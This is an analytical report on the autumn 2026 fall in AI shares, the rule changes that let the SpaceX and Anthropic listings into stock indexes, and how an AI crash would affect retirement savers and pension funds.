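The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 tested how much an index of 500 companies protects investors. The S&P 500 had reached its record on 6 October even though shares in financial, health care and consumer companies were falling, because gains in AI shares outweighed those declines, according to Rao.

On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.4% in afternoon trading and the S&P 500 fell 4%, according to *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections* (Almazora, 2026). Nvidia and Broadcom lost 9%, and the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren lost 13% to 17%. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and several governorships in the midterm elections two days earlier, and investors feared that the winners would slow the building of data centres.

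Shares in the companies that pay for most of the data centres fell much less. Meta lost 3.8%, Amazon 1.7% and Alphabet 1%. A slower build-out would reduce Nvidia's sales but save its customers money. The largest companies do not all depend on the AI forecast in the same way, which counts against the view that concentration is dangerous. But every sector of the S&P 500 fell, and so did companies with little connection to AI.

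On 12 November, Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia for 33 years, resigned as chief executive, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, replaced him temporarily. Nvidia had already lost more than $1 trillion in market value as doubts about his position grew, Basu reports. Its shares fell by as much as another 10% on reports that the board was preparing to remove him, according to The Irish Times' *Nvidia board weighs Huang's future as shares tumble* (2026). The analyst Dan Ives estimated that the company was worth 25% less without Huang. If he is right, one person's departure could take nearly 2% off the S&P 500, given Nvidia's size.

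On 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.6% to 6,918, its seventh loss in a row, and entered a correction. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* that shares in the main chip makers fell 12% to 14% that day and Anthropic's fell about 9% on its second day of trading. At midday the Dow Jones Industrial Average and the equal-weighted S&P 500 were still up, and one analyst said money was leaving technology but not the market. By the close the Dow was in a correction too. Roubini says the Nasdaq-100 was briefly in a bear market. Taiwan's index fell 5.7%, and Japan's and South Korea's each fell about 5%.

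On 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, and Donald Trump said he had persuaded it to do so. The S&P 500 rose about 5% that day, its best since April 2025, and regained about $3 trillion of the $8 trillion it had lost since its peak.

Nvidia lost about $2.8 trillion in market value between 6 October and 20 November, an estimate based on its share prices and its market value of $3.8 trillion on 24 November. That was around a third of the S&P 500's loss. The other companies together fell by about 8%, so without Nvidia the index would not have been in a correction. Nvidia also accounted for about a third of the index's gain on 23 November.

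These figures support both sides. One company in 500 turned an ordinary decline into a correction. But most of the loss came from other companies, and a saver who owned the index lost 11%, while one who owned only Nvidia lost 48%.

AI shares continued to recover on 1 December, when the S&P 500 reached 7,404, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The index fell to 7,302 on 4 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026). That was 5.5% above the November low but 6% to 7% below the October record.

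Corrections do not usually become bear markets. Lichtenberg cites a study by the broker E*Trade, which found that the S&P 500 had entered a correction, closing at least 10% below a record, 14 times since 1983. Five of those corrections became bear markets.

### AI, interest rates and energy prices

AI was not the only possible cause of the fall. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, and the war with Iran was moving oil prices. The table separates these influences.

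| Date | Shares | News about AI | Interest rates and oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | S&P 500 down 4% in the afternoon | Fears for data centre building | Bond yields fell; oil had dropped by up to 20% that week; Fed officials hinted at higher rates |
| 20 November | S&P 500 down 3.6% | Fears of slower data centre growth; Huang's departure | Higher borrowing costs |
| 23 November | S&P 500 up about 5% | Huang's return | – |
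| 1 December | S&P 500 up 0.8% | New Nvidia models and a large order for AMD | Oil up nearly 5%; 90% chance of a rate rise |
| 2 December | S&P 500 flat, Nasdaq Composite down 0.5% | Lawmakers' doubts about Huang's explanations | Ten-year bond yield at 5.08%; oil above $95 a barrel |
| 4 December | S&P 500 down 1.4% | Nvidia led the fall | Weak jobs report |

Cheaper oil and lower bond yields should have helped share prices on 5 November, so they cannot explain the fall. Yields fell partly because frightened investors moved money from shares into government bonds. Talk of higher interest rates probably added some pressure, but it does not explain why chip makers lost so much more than other companies.

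Interest rates mattered more on 20 November, and their effect is harder to separate from that of AI because AI companies borrow so much. Higher borrowing costs can reduce data centre building and lower the value of distant profits. SpaceX had to offer investors a yield of 8.3% to sell $32 billion of debt.

The recovery is better evidence that AI was the main cause. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports that by 2 December oil prices had risen and the ten-year yield was above 5%. Yet the S&P 500 was 7% higher than on 20 November. If rates and energy had caused most of the fall, shares should have struggled to recover under those conditions.

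Companies outside technology gave investors in the S&P 500 more protection in December than in November. On 4 December technology shares fell 3.8% while health care shares rose 1.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026). If technology makes up about a third of the index, its fall accounts for nearly all of the index's loss that day, and the rest of the market barely changed overall. On 5 November, when investors were more frightened, no sector rose to offset the losses.

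## How AI companies enter retirement funds

The fall in November affected savers mainly through companies that had been in stock indexes for years. SpaceX and Anthropic, each worth more than $1 trillion, listed their shares only in 2026. An index fund buys shares in a newly listed company when the company is added to the index the fund tracks, so the rules of a few index providers determine how soon savers own the shares and how much they own. Some pension funds had already bought stakes while the companies were private.

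### The SpaceX and Anthropic listings

SpaceX raised $75 billion in June by selling shares at $135. The price rose above $225 but was back below $135 by early August (Brown, 2026, *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO*). On 4 December the shares closed at $132.01, 38% below the record close of $211.39 on 16 June (Carter, 2026, *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*).

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO on 19 November at $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50, closed near $97 that day and closed below $83 on 25 November. They then climbed to $121.04 on 3 December, which valued the company at $1.58 trillion, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Investors who bought in the IPO had gained 46% in two weeks, and those who bought at the opening price had gained 9%.

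OpenAI is not publicly listed, but it filed confidential paperwork for an IPO in June (AP, 2026). In September, Sam Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026).

### How much of a company an index counts

Most broad indexes weight a company by its free float, the shares that outsiders can trade. The float is small after an IPO because lock-ups bar insiders from selling, most often for 180 days in the US.

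Anthropic's float at the end of its first day follows from the size of the sale:

$81.3 billion / $83 = 0.98 billion shares

0.98 billion × $97 = $95 billion

In an April consultation paper, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) estimated that a float of $100 billion would make up 0.158% of its index of the whole US market. Anthropic's float of $95 billion would therefore make up about 0.15%. The table compares this with two other ways of counting the company, using the same estimates.

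| What the index counts | Value at the first close | Share of the US market | Holding per $100,000 saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free float | $95 billion | 0.15% | $150 |
| Three times the float | $285 billion | 0.45% | $450 |
| All shares | $1.27 trillion | 1.96% | $1,960 |

The last row assumes 13 billion shares, the number implied by MarketWatch's figures, which would mean Anthropic sold 7.5% of the company. If the often-quoted valuation of $1.5 trillion refers to the IPO price, there are about 18 billion shares and Anthropic sold 5.4%. The higher count may include shares that Anthropic has promised to employees but not yet issued. The first row is the same under both counts because it depends only on the shares that can trade.

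SpaceX also started as a small share of index funds. The investment consultancy Callan estimated that $100,000 in Vanguard's total-market fund would initially include $110 to $120 of SpaceX. By 30 June, SpaceX made up about 0.30% or less of most Vanguard index funds, according to Vanguard's *A small step for SpaceX; not a giant leap for indexing*. Single-industry funds can hold a much larger share, and SpaceX made up 2.39% of Vanguard's communication services fund.

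### When each index admits a new company

The S&P 500 has the strictest entry rules. A company must have traded for 12 months, have at least 10% of its shares available to public investors, and have made a profit both in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. Even then, a committee decides whether to add it. Other indexes can admit a very large company within weeks.

| Index | Wait after listing | Treatment of a small float | Profit test | Anthropic's entry |
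|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 12 months | Excludes a float below 10% | Yes | Late 2027 at the earliest |
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days, if among the 40 largest | Counts up to three times the float | No | 21 December |
| Russell 1000 | Five trading days | Requires 5% within 12 months | No | Expected on 11 December |
| CRSP US Total Market | Five trading days | Admits a float worth about $3.3 billion | No | Expected after 25 November's close |
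| S&P Total Market | Five business days after the provider's announcement | Admits a float worth about $11 billion | No | Float large enough |

FitzGerald's *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion* (2026) gives the date for the S&P 500, and Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gives the date for the Russell 1000. Anthropic's wait for the Russell is longer than five days, probably because it listed just before one of the index's half-yearly reviews. MSCI, another large provider, planned to add Anthropic to its large-company index on 1 December, according to Eastmoney's *MSCI将于12月1日把Anthropic纳入大盘股指数* (2026).

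SpaceX met none of the S&P 500's entry requirements when it listed. Kiplinger's *Invested in Index Funds?* put the company's expected float at about 4% and its first-quarter loss at $4.3 billion. SpaceX has since reported a quarterly profit of $4.4 billion, so it may meet the profit requirement by the time its 12-month waiting period ends in June 2027.

Anthropic's difficulty with the S&P test is partly due to accounting, because the test uses net income, which includes the losses on the company's convertible notes. By late 2027, the latest four quarters may no longer include those losses.

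### Who wanted the rules changed

Four index providers loosened their rules between April and June 2026, as SpaceX prepared to list.

Nasdaq made the most disputed changes. Until May, the Nasdaq-100 excluded companies with a float below 10% and counted all the listed shares of any company above that limit. Nasdaq now admits companies with smaller floats but counts no more than three times the float. It also introduced the 15-day entry. Nasdaq's summary of responses (2026) reports that most professional fund managers supported faster entry. Several individual investors objected, in nearly identical letters, that it could direct savers' money into unproven or overpriced shares. Nasdaq first proposed a limit of five times the float, but reduced it to three after some respondents asked for a lower one.

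Nasdaq argues that the new limit is stricter than the old rule. That is true for a company with a float of 20%, which used to enter at its full value and now enters at 60% of it. But the old rule would have kept out SpaceX and Anthropic until more of their shares could trade.

Nasdaq also had a commercial reason to change the rules, because it runs the exchange as well as the index. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, told Global Finance that Nasdaq made the change "as an inducement to listing on Nasdaq". He thought the other providers, which have no such incentive, were only trying to reflect the market better. MarketWatch reports that the prospect of joining the Nasdaq-100 has led some companies to switch exchanges.

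FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell indexes, acted at the request of its clients. Its *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026) reports broad support for faster entry, though a few respondents thought it would harm the index. Clients disagreed about whether to relax the requirements that outsiders hold 5% of the shares and 5% of the votes. FTSE Russell kept both requirements but gave new companies 12 months to meet them if lock-ups were the only obstacle (*Market Consultation*, 2026). No IPO in the previous five years would have been large enough to qualify for the new rule, so its immediate purpose was to deal with SpaceX and similar companies.

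Long before SpaceX listed, the CRSP indexes, which Vanguard's total-market fund follows, admitted new companies after five days. In April CRSP added a test based on the dollar value of a company's float, so that a very large company could enter with only a small percentage of its shares trading. *Big IPO Energy* (2026), published by Morningstar, the indexes' new owner, calls the change "principles-based, not event-driven". But a paper Morningstar published three weeks earlier attributed the change to the growing size of companies at their IPOs. The rule applies to every company, but the coming listings very likely affected its timing.

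S&P Dow Jones Indices considered similar exceptions for the S&P 500. It proposed halving the 12-month wait, and dropping the float and profit tests for companies as large as the 100 biggest in the market. In June it rejected all three changes, saying that size alone should not earn a company an exception (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2026). It loosened the float rule only for its total-market indexes, which are meant to include nearly every stock.

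### What happens when lock-ups end

Index funds have to buy more of a company as its float grows. Morningstar's *The Impact of Mega-IPOs on the CRSP Market Indexes* (2026) predicts that the end of a lock-up will affect index funds more than a company's first entry into an index.

SpaceX's lock-up ends in stages. Brown reported that a release on 6 August could more than quadruple the number of tradable shares. About 1.3 billion more became available in October, and the price fell by about 9% on the day of that release. Carter reports that up to 798 million will follow on 8 December, worth $105 billion and equal to more than eight days of normal trading. About 7.8 billion of the company's 13.6 billion shares, including all of Elon Musk's, remain locked up into 2027.

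Up to 5.8 billion SpaceX shares could trade after 8 December, roughly ten times as many as the company sold in June. At the latest price, they are worth about $770 billion, or 1.2% of the US market by S&P's estimates. SpaceX's index weight will be lower than that if index providers classify some holders as insiders or strategic investors and exclude their shares.

Suppose index funds own 20% of the float of every company in an index. If a lock-up ends and 1 billion more shares count as float, the funds must buy 200 million of them, whatever the price. Early investors can therefore sell the funds up to a fifth of the newly available shares.

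The funds buy after the index providers update the float. Nasdaq and FTSE Russell do this at the next quarterly review, and S&P may spread a large increase over several steps. A rise in float can lead to disproportionately large purchases by funds that track the Nasdaq-100. When a company's float exceeds a third of its shares, that index counts all its listed shares, including those that insiders still cannot sell (Nasdaq, 2026).

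### Whether savers are made to buy what insiders sell

Michael Parekh, who writes the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, compares index funds to geese being force-fed for foie gras. He complains that the funds must buy SpaceX and Anthropic regardless of price, without the year or more of trading that used to come first.

Parekh's strongest example is the Nasdaq-100. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) says that products with more than $800 billion in assets track the index. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that they will buy more than $12 billion of Anthropic stock, twice the figure in Inquisitr's headline.

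JPMorgan's estimate looks the more realistic of the two, based on Nasdaq's own example. In March, a company counted at $180 billion would have made up about 1% of the index. At the price on 3 December, three times Anthropic's float is $356 billion, or about 2% of the index, which would require purchases of $16 billion. The index has probably grown since March, which would reduce that figure. JPMorgan's estimate equals about a tenth of Anthropic's float, and means that $100,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund would include about $1,500 of Anthropic.

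However, at this stage the funds buy mostly from people who bought in the IPO or soon after it, because lock-ups still prevent insiders from selling. The charge better fits the funds' later purchases, after lock-ups end and employees and early investors can sell.

#### Do the purchases raise the price?

Savers would overpay if traders bought a company's shares before it joined an index and then sold them to index funds at a higher price. This used to happen often. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found in *The Disappearing Index Effect* (2022) that companies joining the S&P 500 in the 1990s gained an average of 7.4% more than the market. In the 2010s they gained less than 1% more, even though index funds had grown much larger.

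One reason is that many of these companies moved up from S&P's index of medium-sized companies, so funds that followed the smaller index were selling the shares that S&P 500 funds had to buy. Traders had also become better at predicting which companies would join. Anthropic's entry was easy to predict because Business Standard had published the expected dates before the shares began trading. But no other index funds will be selling Anthropic, and its float is small, so the effect could be larger than the recent average.

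Anthropic's shares rose by nearly 50% in the six trading days to 3 December, adding about $500 billion to its market value. Nasdaq announced the decision that evening. Expected purchases of $12 billion may have contributed to the rise, but they are unlikely to explain most of it, especially as other AI shares were rising too.

#### What index funds paid

The two listings had opposite results for savers. Vanguard said its total-market fund was due to buy such companies after their fifth trading day. If SpaceX listed on 12 June as planned, its fifth day was 18 June, two days after the record close. Anthropic's fifth day was 25 November, when its shares were below the IPO price.

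If a fund had bought SpaceX at its record closing price, a saver with $100,000 would have put about $185 into the company and lost $70 of it by 4 December. If the fund had bought Anthropic at $83, the same saver would have put in about $130 and gained about $60 by 3 December. A fund that buys on a fixed date may therefore buy near a peak or near a low, and two cases are too few to tell which is more common.

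#### Returns after IPOs

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, studied 1,526 US companies that listed between 1975 and 1984. In *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991), he found that their shares returned 34% on average over the three years after the first day of trading, while those of similar established companies returned 62%. Companies that listed in years with many new listings did worst. Ritter concluded that investors are sometimes too optimistic about young, growing companies, and that these companies take advantage of this by selling shares.

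These results support a waiting period, but they may not apply fully to Anthropic and SpaceX. In Ritter's later data, companies with large sales when they listed have done much better than small ones. Few companies have ever listed with sales as large as Anthropic's or SpaceX's.

The end of a lock-up also tends to lower the price. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson of New York University found in *The IPO Lock-Up Period* (2000) that shares fell by 1% to 3% when lock-ups ended, even though investors knew the date in advance. In *DotCom Mania* (2003), they argued that the end of many lock-ups in a short period helped to bring down internet shares in 2000. While insiders could not sell and short sellers had trouble borrowing shares, optimists set the price. When lock-ups ended, people with a lower opinion of the shares could sell.

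SpaceX's 9% fall in October is consistent with this explanation, but the company had also just published its results. Free-float weighting gives savers some protection, because an index fund owns little of a company before its lock-ups end and buys most of its holding afterwards. The protection is weaker in the Nasdaq-100, which counts more shares than the float.

#### The case for early entry

Defenders of early entry say the amounts are too small to do much harm. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) calls the initial effect on most diversified index portfolios modest. If Anthropic did as badly as the average company in Ritter's data, the $150 that a saver with $100,000 held in it would grow to $202 in three years instead of $243, a shortfall of $41. A total-market fund typically charges about $30 a year on $100,000, while a manager who charged 0.5% to avoid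 such companies would cost the saver $500 a year.

The possible loss grows as more of a company's shares become available for public trading. If all of Anthropic's shares counted toward its index weight, the same poor performance would cost about $540 on every $100,000 invested. The small initial weight is therefore a good defence of early entry, but it has little bearing on the purchases that follow.

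Keeping companies out of an index can also be expensive for the funds that track it. Tesla listed in 2010 but joined the S&P 500 only in December 2020, largely because of the profit test. By then its shares had risen more than a hundredfold, and S&P 500 funds had to buy it as one of the largest companies in the index. Yoshimoto and McCarthy write in *Faster large-cap entry to the Russell* that the Russell indexes held some notable winners more than a decade before rival indexes did.

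Yoshimoto and McCarthy work for FTSE Russell, and they chose their examples after the winners were known. An index that admits companies early also admits some that later fail, and Ritter's averages include both the winners and the failures. A fairer test would compare the returns of all the companies that one index admitted early with what the fund's money would have earned elsewhere over the same period.

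Savers who want to avoid new listings can choose an S&P 500 fund, if their employer's plan offers one. This delays the purchase of newly listed shares by at least a year but does not prevent it. If Anthropic passes the index's entry tests in late 2027, the fund may have to buy a much larger holding at once, because more of the shares will be trading.

### Stakes that pension funds bought earlier

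Some retirement savers had a stake in these companies through their pension funds before any index included them. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which pays promised pensions to Canadian teachers, invested in SpaceX in 2019. It also joined the September 2025 funding round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion. If Anthropic had 13 billion shares at its IPO, the IPO price valued it at about $1.1 trillion, six times as much. Each share gained less than that because the company had issued new shares in between.

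AI companies also entered retirement funds through mutual funds. Fidelity's Contrafund, a common choice in US workplace pensions, owned SpaceX shares for years before the IPO. US rules limit such pre-IPO holdings by capping investments that a mutual fund cannot sell quickly at 15% of its assets.

These purchases avoided the jump in price on the first day of trading, but the investors took more risk because they had less information about the companies and could not easily sell. People mostly remember the successful stakes, so those are poor evidence of what pension funds generally earn on private technology companies.

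### Private assets in 401(k) plans

US policy has moved towards letting more savers invest in private companies. Most American workers with a workplace pension have a 401(k) or similar plan, where the payout depends on how the worker's own investments perform. On 7 August 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Democratizing Access to Alternative Assets for 401(k) Investors*. It gave the Labor Department 180 days to re-examine its guidance to employers on private assets.

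Five days later the department withdrew a 2021 statement warning most employers against offering private equity. The law had never banned such investments, and the department had accepted them as part of a diversified fund in a 2020 letter. Employers had avoided them partly because workers can sue over high fees or imprudent choices, so the order also directed the department to look for ways to reduce such lawsuits.

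Supporters argue that companies now stay private for longer, so more of their growth happens before ordinary savers can invest. For example, a 401(k) that could own only listed shares would have missed Anthropic's sixfold rise in value in little more than a year.

Private funds usually charge much more than index funds. A traditional fee is 2% of assets a year plus 20% of the profit. If the investments return 10%, the saver keeps (10% − 2%) × 0.8 = 6.4%. To match a listed fund that returns 10% and charges almost nothing, the private companies would have to return about 14.5% a year.

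Pricing is another difficulty, because savers can usually move their 401(k) money on any day but private shares have no daily price. Suppose two savers own equal parts of a fund that holds $100 of cash and a stake in an AI company, which the fund values at $100 based on the last funding round. AI shares then fall and the stake is really worth $70, but the fund still values it at $100. If one saver leaves at that valuation, she takes all $100 of the cash and the other is left with a stake worth $70. A fair division would have given each of them $85.

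## What a fall in AI shares would do to pensions

Americans had $51.2 trillion in retirement assets at the end of June 2026, a third of all household financial assets, according to the Investment Company Institute's *US Retirement Assets Soar to $51.2 Trillion* (2026). The type of plan determines who would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The amounts in the table come from Almazora's *Retirement assets hit $51.2 trillion as savers keep contributing* (2026).

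| Type of plan | Assets | Who bears a loss first |
|---|---|---|
| Individual retirement accounts (IRAs) | $19.9 trillion | The saver |
| 401(k)s and other defined-contribution plans | $15.0 trillion | The saver |
| Government defined-benefit plans | $10.4 trillion | The government, and so taxpayers |
| Private defined-benefit plans | $3.2 trillion | The employer |
| Annuities outside retirement accounts | $2.7 trillion | The insurer or the saver, depending on the contract |

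Savers therefore bear the risk on about two-thirds of the money. Not all of it is in shares, but 401(k)s and IRAs hold $8.5 trillion in equity mutual funds. Their total holding of shares is higher, because savers also own shares directly and through mixed funds and trusts.

### Defined-benefit plans

A retired teacher with a promised pension receives the same payment after a crash, but the employer must eventually make up any shortfall. Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* estimates that 253 US state and city pension systems have 85% of the assets they need, leaving them $1.13 trillion short. Employers already contribute a record 31.83% of payroll.

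Suppose a government pension plan has promised benefits worth $100 and holds $85, half of it in shares. A 40% fall in shares costs the plan $17 and more than doubles its shortfall, from $15 to $32. The government can then raise taxes, cut other spending, ask employees to contribute more or promise less to new ones. Private employers' plans are better funded, with an average shortfall of 3%, according to the Investment Company Institute's *US Retirement and Education Savings* (2026).

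The 25 largest US public pension systems own between $578 billion and $707 billion of shares in AI-related companies, according to Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*. Colorado's main public fund has 18.7% of its assets in such companies and CalPERS, the largest Californian fund, has 10.4%. If those shares fell by 40% and other assets held their value, Colorado's fund would lose 7.5% of its assets and CalPERS 4.2%. These figures leave out most private stakes and loans to AI companies, but they use a broad definition of AI that includes Apple and Tesla.

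### Norway's state fund

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil income and pays no pensions directly. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value each year, so a loss would reduce the money available for the national budget.

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* describes how the fund's managers estimate the effect of an "AI correction", in which AI spending fails to raise productivity, and investors expect smaller dividends and demand a higher return for owning shares. The managers use past crises and economic models to estimate how much expected dividends, required returns, interest rates and other influences on prices would change, then apply those changes to the fund's holdings at the end of 2025.

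In the test, shares fall by 53% and bonds gain 10%, so the fund loses 35% of its value, or 7.4 trillion kroner (roughly $800 billion). Spending 3% of the fund a year, the government could then spend about 415 billion kroner instead of 639 billion. Nicolai Tangen, the fund's chief executive, warned that tax revenue could fall and welfare costs rise at the same time, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*.

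The managers chose an extreme scenario and consider it unlikely. When they applied the price changes of 2008–09 to the same holdings, shares lost 41% and the fund 30%. A researcher quoted by DW puts the loss in the AI test at 18%. That figure does not match the fund's own and may come from an earlier version.

The gain on bonds is uncertain because it depends on central banks cutting interest rates. If they raised rates as they did in 2022, the fund's bonds would lose 14%, and its total loss in an AI correction would be about 42% instead of 35%. In early December 2026, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates.

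### How much savers hold in shares

Many defined-contribution savers own a target-date fund, which moves from shares into bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches. Vanguard's funds hold 90% in shares at age 25, 50% at 65 and 30% seven years after the target date, according to its *Target Retirement Series specifications* (2026). According to *2026 Target-Date Fund Landscape* (Roy, Kim and Reyna, 2026), Vanguard manages 37% of the $4.8 trillion in US target-date funds, and the typical fund holds 93% in shares for people 45 years from retirement, up from 89% a decade earlier.

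Few of these savers choose their shares. ProMarket reports that 84% of savers in plans run by Vanguard had money in target-date funds, and 71% of those kept their whole account in one. But Vanguard found that about half of its savers aged 55 and over did not rely on a single target-date fund, a balanced fund or a managed account, and that their holdings of shares varied widely. On average, shares made up 61% of the 401(k) balances of savers in their sixties at the end of 2023, compared with Vanguard's 50%.

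British savers own the same American companies through world indexes. Professional Pensions' *Is it right to have 25% of DC pensions invested in just* reports that most UK defined-contribution money is in funds that track global shares, and that the Magnificent Seven made up about a quarter of one global index, the MSCI World. If those seven shares fell 40% and the others held steady, the index would fall about 10%. The loss on a whole pension may be smaller, because default funds often hold other assets. Using 2024 data, MoneyWeek's *Magnificent Seven stocks* estimated that about £2,033 of a typical £20,000 UK pension was invested in the seven companies.

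### Two savers with $100,000

Suppose two savers, aged 30 and 64, each have $100,000. The younger has 90% in shares and the older has 50%, with the rest in bonds, whose price does not change. If shares in the index's seven largest companies fell by 40% and the rest did not change, the index would fall by 14%. A fall of that size in both savers' shares would cost the younger saver $12,600 and the older one $7,000. If all shares fell by 40%, the losses would be $36,000 and $20,000.

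The younger saver loses more at first, but the later effect depends on whether a saver is buying or selling. Suppose the younger saver pays in $5,000 a year for ten years while the older one withdraws $5,000 a year. Shares stay at their lower price for those ten years, then return to the old one. Each fund keeps its own proportions of shares and bonds constant and, for simplicity, earns no dividends or interest.

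| | Saver aged 30 | Saver aged 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance just after a 14% fall | $87,400 | $93,000 |
| Balance just after a 40% fall | $64,000 | $80,000 |
| Ten years later, if shares never fell | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Ten years later, after a 14% fall and recovery | $157,500 | $46,500 |
| Ten years later, after a 40% fall and recovery | $182,400 | $40,000 |

The crash leaves the younger saver better off, because they spend ten years buying shares at low prices. The older saver is selling at those prices and has few shares left by the time the market recovers. If the older saver's fund also cuts shares to 30% of its holdings before the recovery, as Vanguard's would, only $36,000 remains.

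A quick recovery would spare the older saver. If prices never recovered, the younger saver would have $114,000 instead of $150,000, a loss of 24%, and the older one would have $30,000 instead of $50,000, a loss of 40%. The case without a recovery matters if AI shares are in a bubble, because there would then be no reason to expect a quick return to the old price.

### What happened after 2000 and 2008

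Recoveries can take longer than ten years. An investor who bought large US shares at the peak in August 2000 and reinvested all dividends did not regain the original purchasing power until 2013. One who bought at the October 2007 peak also recovered in about 2013. The Nasdaq index did not pass its 2000 peak, after inflation, until about 2018.

Account balances usually recover sooner than share prices because savers keep paying in. In a database kept by the Employee Benefit Research Institute and the Investment Company Institute, the average balance of people who had held a 401(k) account since 2003 fell by about a quarter in 2008. Total 401(k) assets fell from $8.0 trillion to $6.8 trillion in 2022, then rose to $7.9 trillion in 2023 and $9.0 trillion in 2024.

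Neither crash seems to have delayed retirement much on average. In *Bulls, Bears, and Retirement Behavior* (2006), the economists Courtney Coile and Phillip Levine found no evidence that the rise and fall of share prices around 2000 drove overall trends in when Americans retired. Few older households owned enough shares for the swings to matter.

Alan Gustman, Thomas Steinmeier and Nahid Tabatabai reached a similar conclusion about the 2008 crash, using a long-running survey of older Americans. People aged 53 to 58 in 2006 held only about 15% of their wealth in shares, counting future Social Security and pension payments as wealth. The economists' model of retirement decisions predicted that the crash would delay retirement by an average of 1.5 months.

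Unemployment may affect when people retire more than share prices do. In *The Market Crash and Mass Layoffs* (2009), Coile and Levine used 30 years of US survey data and found that, among workers aged 62 to 69, low share returns led the more educated to retire later, while high unemployment pushed the less educated out of work earlier. They predicted that the 2008 crisis would cause more early retirements than delayed ones, with the effect of unemployment almost 50% larger than that of share prices.

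The Investment Company Institute also describes a study of tax records that followed Americans aged 55 in 2000 until they were 72. They lived through both crashes shortly before or around retirement. At every age, the typical person's spendable income, after inflation, was more than 90% of their late-fifties average. In much of the income range, though, a quarter of people had about 70% or less of that average at age 72. Social Security, which does not depend on share prices, supported nearly all of the group. The study cannot show how much better off they would have been without the crashes.

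These results are only a partial guide to a crash in AI shares, because workers now depend more on their own investments. Defined-contribution plans held about a third of the money in US workplace pensions in 1995 and more than half by 2025.

### How lost wealth reduces spending

Somebody whose retirement account has shrunk may put off buying a car to save more, and if many people do the same, employers cut jobs. Rising wealth has the opposite effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) attributed about a quarter of US economic growth in 2024 to extra spending from greater household wealth.

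In October 2025, Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the IMF, estimated that a crash like that of the early 2000s could cost American households more than $20 trillion, or about 70% of a year's GDP, India Weekly reports. Foreign investors could lose another $15 trillion, according to Finviz. Gopinath's estimate is the best known, but other estimates of the loss to American households are lower.

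| Estimate | Loss to US households | Effect on the US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Gopinath, October 2025 | More than $20 trillion | Consumption growth 3.5 points lower, GDP growth about 2 points lower |
| Econbrowser | $13.3 trillion | Consumption 1.9% to 3% lower, over several years |
| The Economist | 8% of net worth | Spending cut equal to 1.6% of GDP |

Gopinath's growth figures come from The Indicator from Planet Money (2025). In May 2026 she raised her estimate of the hit to US GDP to about 2.5 percentage points and said the loss of wealth alone could cause a recession, according to Axios' *How global economic imbalances resemble an ancient parable* (2026). The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark* also concludes that the cut in spending would be enough to cause a recession.

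The estimates differ mainly because they assume different falls in share prices. Econbrowser's *What If?* takes the $51 trillion of shares and mutual funds that US households owned in mid-2025 and reduces it by 26%, the fall in the market's value in the year to late 2001. Gopinath's $20 trillion is 39% of the same total. A larger assumed fall is a likelier explanation for her figure than Econbrowser's suggestion that she may have included shares owned by foreigners, because she counts foreigners' losses separately.

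The estimates differ less on how households would respond. Econbrowser assumes that households eventually cut their yearly spending by 3 to 5 cents for each dollar they lose. Americans spend about $21 trillion a year, so a 3.5% cut would be $735 billion, or nearly 4 cents per dollar of Gopinath's $20 trillion loss. The lower end of Econbrowser's range may be more accurate for losses on shares, because rich households own most shares and can absorb losses without spending much less. A cut spread over several years is also less likely to cause a recession than the same cut made in one year.

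A recession could also take away the younger saver's advantage. In the earlier example, a saver who lost their job after the 40% fall and made no contributions for ten years would end up with $102,400 instead of $182,400.

### Ways to reduce the risk

In October 2026 the UK's Pensions Regulator told pension scheme trustees to look for AI exposure across all their schemes' investments. Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios* says trustees should test the portfolio against a severe fall and check whether their other assets would still offer protection. The guidance lets trustees decide what to change.

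Every way of reducing the exposure also reduces the gain if AI shares keep rising. Suppose a saver has $100,000 in an index fund with 40% in its ten largest companies. The example assumes that in a bust those ten companies fall by 40%, the others by 10% and foreign shares by 15%. If the boom continues, the ten gain 60%, the others 10% and foreign shares 15%. Bonds return 4% in either case. The last column shows how likely a bust would have to be for each choice to match the whole market's average return.

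| Choice | After a bust | After a further boom | Break-even chance of a bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole market | $78,000 | $130,000 | – |
| Give all 500 companies equal weight | $89,400 | $111,000 | 63% |
| Cap the ten largest at 20% in total | $84,000 | $120,000 | 63% |
| Move half into foreign shares | $81,500 | $122,500 | 68% |
| Move 30% into bonds | $85,800 | $122,200 | 50% |

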